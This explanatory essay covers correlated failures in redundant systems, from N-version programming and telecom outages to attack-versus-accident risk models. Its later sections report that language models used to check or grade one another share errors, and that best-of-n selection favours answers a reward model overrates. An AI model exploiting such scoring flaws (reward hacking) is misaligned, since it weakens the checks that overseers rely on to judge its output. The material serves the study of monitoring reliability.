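In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs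 and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only 127 such inputs. At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would be expected to produce fewer than one. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

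We can also calculate from these counts how much voting would have helped. In a randomly chosen group of three versions, at least two fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, so the group fails about 19 times less often than a single version. If failures were independent, the group would fail on about one input in a million, or 640 times less often. An overlap of only about 2 percent (β for an average pair of versions) was enough to lose most of that benefit.

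### Inputs that are hard for everyone

According to Knight and Leveson, about half of the faults in the programs involved more than one version. One launch condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one joint failure would have been less than 1 percent.

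The shared faults affected versions from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a theory by Eckhardt and Lee that makes this precise. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

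E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The usual calculation for independent failures includes only (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. It leaves out the variance, which measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread across inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, two versions will fail together more often than this calculation predicts, even if their programmers never communicated.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each with a 10 percent chance of making a version fail, and the other inputs never cause a failure. Each version then fails on an average of one input in 1,000, and two versions fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²). That is almost the same result as in the beta-factor model with a β of 10 percent, although here no single event disables both versions.

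The programmers' mistakes were still random errors, but the inputs on which they did damage were far from evenly spread.

Quite different mistakes can also make versions fail together. Bishop gives the example of an output that is true if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version. If this happens on 1 percent of inputs, otherwise independent mistakes will show up together 100 times as often as one would expect from the visible failure rates. The anti-missile program combines many conditions in this way, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

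Joint failures can also be rarer than they would be if failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller refined the theory to allow for teams whose methods differ so much that the inputs one team finds hard are easy for the other. Bishop describes a pair of faults in a nuclear reactor protection program that never caused a joint failure, because one could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0.

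### The reply from defenders of the method

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used small programs that students wrote as classwork, without proper development standards. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. One of them also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when a majority of its programs make the same error, so different errors on the same input should not count as a system failure.

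In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no evidence that the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 versions tested for it, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and found that failures weren't independent. Even if versions make different errors on the same input, a system that produces no usable result when it needs one has also failed.

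The critics were probably right that a better process helps. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, three versions voting together failed a quarter as often as one, although figures in Knight and Leveson's reply work out to a thirtieth. A later flight-control experiment with clearer specifications and more thorough testing produced fewer similar faults, and three versions failed about a thirteenth as often as one, or about a 58th as often when the voting system's ability to correct errors was included.

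The two sides disagreed less about whether the method works than their tone suggests. Knight and Leveson claimed only that it could be less reliable than calculations assuming independent failures predict, not that it was useless. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed their data and concluded that several average versions may well be better than one good one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that multi-version systems are more reliable on average.

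But an average improvement is not enough to certify an aircraft. Knight and Leveson cite a requirement that a critical system fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule from random testing, showing this directly with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing separate versions and multiplying their failure rates would take less time, but it is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates either.

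### A recovery process that spread the failure

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance telephone switches in New York developed a minor hardware problem. The switch stopped accepting new calls while it ran a four-to-six-second recovery procedure, according to the company's technical account (AT&T, 1990). About half of the calls dialled on the network that day failed, as Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, and the network did not work normally again until 11:30 p.m.

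Bellovin (2016), in *Risks of Computers*, explains how the problem spread. When the New York switch recovered, it notified neighbouring switches, which triggered a flaw in their software. If two call attempts then reached a neighbour within a hundredth of a second, its processor crashed and a backup took over, which could crash in the same way. When these processors restarted, they notified their own neighbours, and the cycle continued.

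The flaw behind the AT&T outage was a single misplaced instruction. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, an account of the outage, says that AT&T introduced it into the recovery software of all 114 switches in a December update, despite rigorous testing. More than 50 million calls failed in nine hours.

The hardware problem was a random error that by itself would have stopped one switch from taking calls for about six seconds. The recovery messages then spread the failure from one weak point to the next, so no further random errors were needed to reach the other 113. A saboteur who knew about the flaw but could only briefly disrupt one switch could hardly have done much more damage.

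A backup can also fail because the problem that stopped the original system is passed on to it. Bellovin says this happened in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, when the alarm program on a control-room server failed. The backup server took over as intended, but the program moved its data there and crashed again. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a very large number of machines likewise had the same faulty software.

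### Faults that look different to different computers

Redundancy works well when one unit fails without affecting anything else. The Space Shuttle had four identical main computers. In the first drop test of the prototype, *Enterprise*, vibration broke a solder joint in one of them, and according to Bellovin, the other three worked correctly.

On 13 May 2008, however, while a shuttle was on the ground being prepared for mission STS-124, its four computers began to disagree. Driscoll reports that one computer disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later only two still agreed. During troubleshooting, those two disagreed as well. The cause was a cracked diode, a small electronic part in a box that sent messages to all four computers. The computers and the connections between them were healthy.

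The cracked diode behaved like a capacitor, so the signal was weak at the start of each message and then grew stronger. Every receiver has a slightly different threshold for telling a 1 from a 0, so some recognised the first bits of a message and others did not. As a result, the computers received different data from the same transmission. The faulty box repeated such messages 25 times a second.

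Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, which Driscoll defines as one that shows different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a story that computer scientists used in 1982 to describe the problem, in which generals have to agree on an attack although some of them may be traitors. A cracked diode can have the same effect as a traitor who deliberately tells each general something different. Shuttle computers had already had such a fault more than 25 years earlier, in a laboratory. A technician had fitted a resistor with the wrong value, and the resulting reflections in the cable split the four computers into two pairs.

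Such a fault defeats simple voting because each healthy computer can disagree with the others. A system that shuts down any outvoted computer may then shut down healthy ones. To prevent this, the computers can first compare the data each received and agree on one version.

Driscoll also explains why these faults are more common than one might expect. A part that wears out gradually, rather than failing instantly, can pass through a range in which its signal is neither clearly a 1 nor clearly a 0. This range can be wider than the ranges for a proper 1 or 0.

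Experienced designers may still dismiss such a fault as impossible. Driscoll estimates that a typical designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Even if the designer saw no failures in that time, the failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000 per hour, which is 600,000 times the limit of one in a billion. Driscoll's evidence is a collection of cases, so it doesn't show how often Byzantine faults occur. He notes that descriptions of rare faults in real systems are hard to find, partly because organisations don't like to admit failures.

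### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check the work of another, assuming that the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
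|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong answer may be more plausible than the others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. But someone relying on a second model as a check has much the same problem whether the models agree because of similar training or because the question is misleading.

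Choosing a model from a different company helps only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more than company, and the more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to agree, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study by Goel and colleagues, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

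Suppose two models each get 20 percent of four-option questions wrong, and the second checks the first by answering the same questions and accepting any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the checker would accept 6.7 percent of the first model's errors (0.2 × 1/3). If they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, as on Helm, it would accept 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6). Both figures assume that the checker is wrong on 20 percent of the questions the first model gets wrong. If it were wrong on half of them, it would accept 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6).

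Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader consistently overestimated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same ones. It also underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

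Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

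| | Students, 1986 | AI systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Failures of an average version, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of an average group of three, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |

The average AI-written program failed about half as often as the average student's, but when programs voted in groups of three, the AI-written groups failed more than three times as often as the student groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the others failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. This is roughly what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs shared one weakness and a group failed whenever it included at least two of those 18.

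Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap. Shape of Code's breakdown of the results implies that at least 416 of the 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not blame the same specification for their students' shared faults. Some of the apparent failures in 2026 may therefore reflect reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous passage that differ from the one used in the new reference program. The new experiment also used different inputs, so the comparison between students and AI systems is only approximate.

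A similar pattern can affect people who face many automated decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have received no invitation. When each firm used a different language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so some of the rejections may not have been errors.

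A second model can still be a useful check, since it will catch errors it doesn't share. Asking the same model again can catch only errors that vary between attempts. But a checker that is right 95 percent of the time overall may miss far more than 5 percent of another model's errors, because those errors are concentrated on questions the checker also tends to get wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pair of models against known correct answers. For a checker, this means giving it real errors made by the model it will check and counting how many it accepts.

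## Accidents and attacks on infrastructure, and how to defend against each

Telecom operators in the European Union must report significant outages to their national regulators and state the cause. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, collects these reports every year. It measures the damage in user-hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the outage's length in hours.

### Outages by cause

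ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents with a total loss of 1,743 million user-hours.

| Cause | Incidents, 2023 | User-hours lost, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | User-hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 96 | 3,439 million | 113 | 548 million |
| Human error | 32 | 181 million | 35 | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 72 million | 25 | 605 million |
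| Malicious action | 16 | 214 million | 15 | 184 million |

About nine in ten incidents in both 2023 and 2024 were accidents, if storms and floods count as accidents. The average attack caused the loss of around 13 million user-hours in 2023 and 12 million in 2024. The average accident accounted for 26 million in 2023 but 9 million in 2024, so attacks look half as damaging as accidents in the first year and 1.4 times as damaging in the second.

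A few kinds of accident cause most of this variation. Faulty software changes caused the loss of 2,731 million user-hours in 2023, and eight floods caused the loss of 318 million in 2024. ENISA attributed 90 percent of the 5,106 million user-hours lost in 2021 to human error.

Cable cuts allow a closer comparison, because people cut cables both by mistake and on purpose. In 2024, 14 cuts caused by human error led to the loss of 17 million user-hours, an average of 1.2 million each. Seven malicious cuts led to the loss of 61 million, an average of 8.7 million each, or about seven times as much. There were few incidents, and an incident can have several causes, so some of the lost hours may have nothing to do with the cable. The figures also leave out cuts too minor to report. If most of those were accidents, as seems likely, the real gap between the averages is wider.

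Some of the other malicious incidents were not attempts to cause an outage. Three cable thefts led to the loss of 30 million user-hours. A thief presumably chooses a cable for the price of its metal and how easy it is to reach, so the outage is a side effect, as it is when a contractor digs where the ground is cheapest. Three cases of arson accounted for 93 million lost user-hours, half the total for malicious actions.

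Attacks cause most of the losses among trust service providers, another industry that reports to ENISA. These providers issue electronic signatures and the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), six attacks account for 571 million of the 618 million user-hours lost, and 38 accidents for the rest. The average attack caused about 80 times as many lost user-hours as the average accident, but with only six attacks, one or two could account for most of the total. Some of the lost time may also come from the defenders' response. In one example, ransomware hit a provider without reaching the systems that handle signatures, but the provider disconnected everything as a precaution.

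Combining more industries doesn't give a clearer answer. ENISA also keeps a database that covers energy, transport, health and other sectors. For 2024, it lists 466 malicious incidents with 805 million lost user-hours and 753 system failures with 619 million, so the average attack caused about twice as many lost user-hours as the average system failure. For 2025, it lists 941 malicious incidents with 22 million lost user-hours and 447 system failures with 187 million, so the average system failure caused 18 times as many as the average attack.

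Changes in reporting may explain part of the reversal. CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post from Austria's computer emergency response team, notes that new EU reporting rules are taking effect at different times in different countries. In the Austrian data, malicious incidents make up a much higher share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones. The post concludes that the EU-wide figures are not yet fit for making decisions.

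Financial companies also report mostly accidents. The EU's three financial supervisors (the ESAs) published their first overview, the *2025 report on major ICT related incidents*, in 2026. System failures made up 51 percent of the major incidents, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, and almost a third of all incidents started with a third party, such as a supplier. Ten percent were related to cybersecurity, according to a summary by another law firm, Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA* (2026).

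### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

Two of the most expensive computer failures so far, one an attack and the other an accident, both began with a software update.

The NotPetya attack began on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for it. The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. By controlling one small software firm, they gained a way into much of the country's economy. The malware then spread by itself through company networks, including those of multinationals with an office in Ukraine.

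The accident happened on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but the checking program was also faulty.

| | NotPetya (attack) | CrowdStrike update (accident) |
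|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | No reliable total; the shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs | About 8.5 million, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Estimated losses | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| Duration | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's systems, longer at some other companies | File withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 99 percent of the usual number of machines online after ten days |
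| Recoverability | Data lost unless a backup survived | Data intact; deleting one file fixed the machine, usually by hand |

The loss estimates are too uncertain to show which event was worse. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya is a White House estimate with no published breakdown, which Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The losses he listed for six large companies add up to about $2.3 billion. The $5.4 billion figure for CrowdStrike comes from a model by the insurance analytics firm Parametrix that covers only the largest US companies, the Fortune 500, and excludes Microsoft.

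The accident could cost a single company as much as the attack. Delta Air Lines put its loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $500 million and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Maersk estimated its loss from NotPetya at $250 million to $300 million. Other airlines recovered from the CrowdStrike outage much faster than Delta, and CrowdStrike blamed part of the delay on Delta's own systems.

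The accident reached so many machines because CrowdStrike's updates go to millions of computers within minutes, and its software has deep access to Windows. A mistake in an ordinary part of a program has to coincide with some other weakness to do serious damage, but a mistake in such an update can do it alone. M.E.Doc's update system was a similar weak point, but the attackers had to find it and break in.

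NotPetya did more damage to each machine than CrowdStrike's faulty update did. It encrypted the disk and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not bring the data back because the malware kept no usable key. A programming mistake is much more likely to crash a computer than to encrypt its disk. Someone with the same intent as NotPetya's attackers who had taken over CrowdStrike's update channel could presumably have done far more damage than the faulty file did.

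An accident also limited the damage from NotPetya. Maersk had around 150 servers that controlled access to its network and continually copied their data to one another. The copying protected the company against losing any one server, but the malware wiped every server it could reach. Greenberg reports that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that server before the attack.

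### What the totals leave out

Even perfect outage statistics would not show the most damage a capable attacker could do, because they would include few attacks, most of them simple. The EU had 1,930 reported telecom incidents from 2012 to 2024, and only 114 were malicious. Nearly half of those 114 were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic.

Many attackers also have reasons not to cause an outage. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, counts at least 174 groups active against those institutions and the organisations around them. Espionage and prepositioning (gaining access to a system and keeping it for later use) made up 38 percent of the recorded activity. A spy who disrupts a network risks losing access to it, and outage statistics don't include intruders who are still waiting for a war to begin.

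Attackers at the other extreme mainly want attention. ENISA analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, according to its announcement, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* reports that political activists carried out almost 80 percent of them, and that most of these were denial-of-service attacks with little effect. Including these low-impact attacks makes the average attack look mild.

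Accident records have a different bias, because people tend to fix the weaknesses that accidents expose. After its outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages, so that a faulty one would reach only a few machines at first. The statistics will still include that accident, although the weakness behind it may be gone, and they leave out weaknesses that have never caused an accident. Companies also fix the holes that attackers use, but the attackers can then look for others.

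European telecom incidents cause no more lost user-hours than a decade ago, although there are more of them, and repairs may be one reason. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that the networks are becoming more resilient. They also note that most countries have lowered the reporting threshold in recent years, which would add many small incidents but few lost hours even if the networks had not changed.

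### Whether an attack has a probability

If conditions stay roughly the same, last year's rate of accidents is a reasonable forecast for this year's. Attacks don't have a stable rate like this, because attackers respond to what defenders do.

In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended using ordinary risk analysis for terrorism. Analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage a success would do. They regarded every probability as a judgement that depends on what the analyst knows, so they saw "no fundamental difference", as Brown and Cox quote them, between judging an attack and judging a natural hazard. On this view, an expert can be uncertain about a terrorist's plans in the same sense as about the state of a valve. A government also has to divide its budget, and expected damage gives it a common scale for comparing risks.

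Brown and Cox reply that the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker knows, which may be quite different from what the defender knows. In one of their examples, the attacker is unsure which attack would work and tries the one that the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. The experts' forecast is therefore always right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

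An attacker can also wait for a good moment. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. An attack on a random day succeeds half the time. If the attacker knows each day's chance and strikes only when it is at least 90 percent, the attack succeeds 95 percent of the time, after an average wait of ten days. A defender who used the average over all days would underestimate the chance of success by almost half. But accidents happen on random days, so the average is the right figure for them.

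The attacker's knowledge can change which defence is best. Brown and Cox return to their example of an attacker with two plans, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with a 60 percent chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 of them, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan succeeds.

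If the attacker can't learn anything more, B is the attacker's better choice. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), and light protection against both saves 480,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and uses A when B would fail, heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives. But light protection against both saves 576,000, because it also helps in the 12 percent of cases where the attacker switches to A and succeeds. A defender who doesn't know about the attacker's research would choose heavy protection against B, which saves fewer lives in this case.

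Brown and Cox's numbers only partly support their further conclusion that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans. They argue that the attacker then gives up if neither plan would work. The chance of an attack does fall from 100 to 72 percent, but all of those attacks succeed. Without any protection, the chance of a successful attack is also 72 percent when the attacker can research only B.

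Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and their own example does so with ordinary probabilities. They object only to treating the attacker's choice as a fixed property of the world. They recommend that a defender who can't tell what the attacker knows consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad.

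In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua propose a method between the two positions. The defender models the decision as the attacker might see it, with a range of possible aims and beliefs, and calculates how often each attack would be the attacker's best choice. This gives a probability for each attack, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but the probability comes from a model of the attacker's reasoning rather than from past frequencies. The attacker may be reasoning about the defender in the same way, so the analysis could go on forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add.

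A rough probability of attack is sometimes enough to choose a defense. In one example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. An attempted hijacking would succeed 10 percent of the time with marshals and 80 percent without them. On a scale of the government's preferences, the outcomes with marshals are worth 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Without marshals, the values are 100 and 10. If q is the probability of an attempted hijacking, the average value is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without. Marshals are therefore worthwhile if q is above 31 percent. Two experts who put q at 50 and 90 percent would both choose marshals, even though they disagree about the threat.

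### Concentrating or evening out the protection

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how a defender should divide a limited budget between several sites when the threat is chance and when it is a strategic attacker. It assumes that each unit of money reduces the possible damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected damage most, while against a strategic attacker the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

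Suppose site A would lose 100 if struck and site B would lose 60. Each unit of protection prevents one unit of loss at the site if it is struck, and the budget is 50 units. One accident occurs, hitting A with a probability of 10 percent and B with a probability of 90 percent. A unit spent on A then saves 0.1 on average, and a unit spent on B saves 0.9, so the whole budget should go to B. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

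A strategic attacker who can see this allocation will strike A and cause a loss of 100. To minimize the worst loss, the defender should spend 45 on A and 5 on B. An attack on either site would then cause a loss of 55, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Spreading protection in this sense means evening out the possible damage, even though most of the money still goes to A.

| Spending on A and B | Loss if A is hit | Loss if B is hit | Average loss from chance | Loss to a strategist |
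|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 31.25 and 18.75 | 68.75 | 41.25 | 44 | 68.75 |
| 45 and 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The middle row shows the money divided in proportion to what each site could lose. Golany and colleagues describe this as common practice but find that it is not the best policy against either chance or a strategist. In the example, it more than doubles the average loss from chance and lets a strategist do 25 percent more damage than the best defense would allow.

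The extreme allocation against chance depends on every unit of protection working as well as the last. In practice, the first fence around a site probably helps more than the fifth. With diminishing returns, some of the money would go to A even if nobody attacked it deliberately.

Defenders often don't know whether the threat they face is strategic. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) considers an attacker who may choose targets strategically or strike them with fixed probabilities. The paper compares the government's expected losses when the government knows how likely each type is, when it wrongly assumes a strategic attacker, and when it wrongly assumes a non-strategic one. Assuming a strategic attacker was generally the better of the two assumptions, even when the chance that the attacker was not strategic was well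 above 50 percent.

In the two-site example, preparing for a strategic strike is also better when random and strategic strikes are equally likely. Preparing for a strategic strike when the strike is random raises the expected loss by 36, from 19 to 55, while the opposite mistake raises it by 45, from 55 to 100. If s is the probability that the strike is strategic, protecting only B gives an expected loss of 100s + 19(1 − s), while the 45–5 split always gives 55. The split is better if s is above 4/9, or about 44 percent.

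Attacks make up a much smaller share than that in most of the outage records. If a defender expected 8 percent of strikes to be strategic, as in the European telecom figures for 2024, protecting only B would give an average loss of about 25, while the split would still give 55. A defender who wants to minimise the average loss should then prepare for accidents. But if a loss of 100 would be ruinous and one of 55 bearable, the split may still be worth its higher average loss. The 8 percent is also a past frequency, and attacks may become more common if an attacker notices that A is unprotected.

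### When protection changes the attacker's effort

An attacker can respond to protection by trying harder or giving up, as well as by choosing another target. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a government that has to divide its money between the two dangers. In the model, the chance of damage from a disaster depends only on how much the government spends against it. The chance of damage from an attack also depends on the attacker's effort, which the attacker chooses by weighing the prospect of damage against the cost of the effort.

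A simple formula shows how more protection can either raise or lower an attacker's effort. Suppose an attacker who puts effort a into overcoming protection d succeeds with probability a/(a + d). Success adds 100 to the attacker's payoff, and each unit of effort subtracts 1. The attacker then does best with an effort of 10√d − d, as long as d is below 100.

| Protection | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage |
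|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the protection from 4 to 25 makes the attacker try harder. The chance of damage falls only to 50 percent, whereas it would have fallen to 39 percent if the effort had stayed at 16. Beyond 25, more protection makes the attack less profitable, so the effort declines until the attacker gives up at 100. This kind of deterrence works only if the attacker knows about the protection, so keeping defences secret can weaken it, even though secrecy can also hide weak points.

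The attacker's response also affects how much the government should spend on protection against natural disasters. With 64 units protecting a site against attack, one more unit reduces the chance of damage by about 0.6 percentage points, but an analyst who assumed that the attacker's effort would stay at 16 would expect only 0.25. At 4 units, the analyst would expect a reduction of about 4 points per unit, while the true figure is about 2.5. Ignoring the attacker's response can therefore lead a government to spend too little on flood protection when its defences against attack are weak, and too much when they are strong.

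## Selection without intent: best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

An attacker chooses a target because hitting it does damage. But a process can also select the one dangerous option among many when nobody wants damage, like the contractor who digs a trench where the ground is cheapest. How much this raises the risk depends on how many options the process compares and what it scores them on. The number of options can range from one to millions, so there is a continuous scale from a random error to a full search.

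### Keeping the best of n

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling, which developers often use to get better answers from language models. The model writes n answers to the same question, another program scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The distribution the answers come from is called the base distribution. Selection gets stronger as n grows, from none at n = 1 to something close to a full search when n is very large.

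Suppose a single draw from the base distribution is harmful with probability p. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n candidates is, so

P(winner is harmful) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If p is one in a million and n is 100, the winner is harmful at most one time in 10,000.

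The middle expression is also the chance that at least one of n random errors hits a weak point. Using the best of 100 candidates can therefore be as dangerous as carrying out all 100, but no more dangerous. A service that answers a million requests a day would average one harmful answer a day without selection, and up to 100 with it.

### Whether harmful actions score well

The risk reaches this bound only if a harmful candidate always outscores the harmless ones. If score and harm are unrelated, every candidate is equally likely to win, and the risk stays at p however large n is. If harmful candidates always score lowest, one can win only if all n are harmful, so the risk falls to p^n and selection makes the system safer.

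Suppose instead that a harmful action outscores a share u of the ordinary ones. Selection picks it if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(n − 1). Any of the n candidates could be the harmful one, so as long as np is small, selection multiplies the original risk by about n·u^(n − 1).

| Ordinary actions that the harmful one outscores | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
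|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 0.02 | under × 0.001 | under × 0.001 |
| 90% | × 3.9 | × 0.003 | under × 0.001 |
| 99% | × 9.1 | × 37 | × 0.04 |
| 99.9% | × 9.9 | × 91 | × 368 |
| 100% | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |

With 100 candidates, selection makes a harmful action more likely only if it outscores about 95 percent of the ordinary ones. Even an action that outscores 99 percent becomes rare again with 1,000 candidates, because some ordinary action usually scores higher. Only actions with the very highest scores keep becoming more likely as n grows. A large scoring error can put an action in that group by raising its score above those of all the accurately scored actions.

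### Answers that score too well

Researchers have measured this effect in language models, where the scores usually come from a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. As n grew, accuracy first improved and then declined, even though the winning answers' scores kept rising. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

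A small example reproduces the pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model scores correct answers above all other wrong answers.

| Candidates | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
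| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates nearly eliminates errors, but choosing from 1,000 gives worse results than taking the first answer, even though the scores improve steadily as the number of candidates grows.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If developers can measure the true quality of a sample of answers, they can therefore find the best n using the paper's method, HedgeTune.

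Choosing n well doesn't remove the scoring errors. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can choose answers using a reward model's scores. The limit is stricter when the reward model's typical error is larger and when the base model produces the ideal answer less often. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1. If the base model gives the ideal answer one time in 16, any method will in some cases fall at least 0.1 short of the ideal on average. If it gives the ideal answer one time in 100, the shortfall can be at least 0.25.

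Better methods can at least prevent the decline. Huang and colleagues propose one that discounts high scores where the reward model may be wrong, and prove that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K showed the same rise and fall with ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with a different cautious method. These experiments measured wrong answers to maths problems, which are rarely dangerous. They show how selection can favour a rare kind of failure, but not how often the actions that a reward model overrates would be harmful.

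### Selecting again and again

Best-of-n sampling selects only once, while an evolutionary algorithm selects over many generations. In each generation, it makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps those that score best. The next generation starts from those designs, so the bound of np applies only to a single generation. If a feature appears in one design in a million, three generations that each make it 100 times as common can spread it to almost every design. Fuzzers that keep useful inputs outperform blind guessing in the same way.

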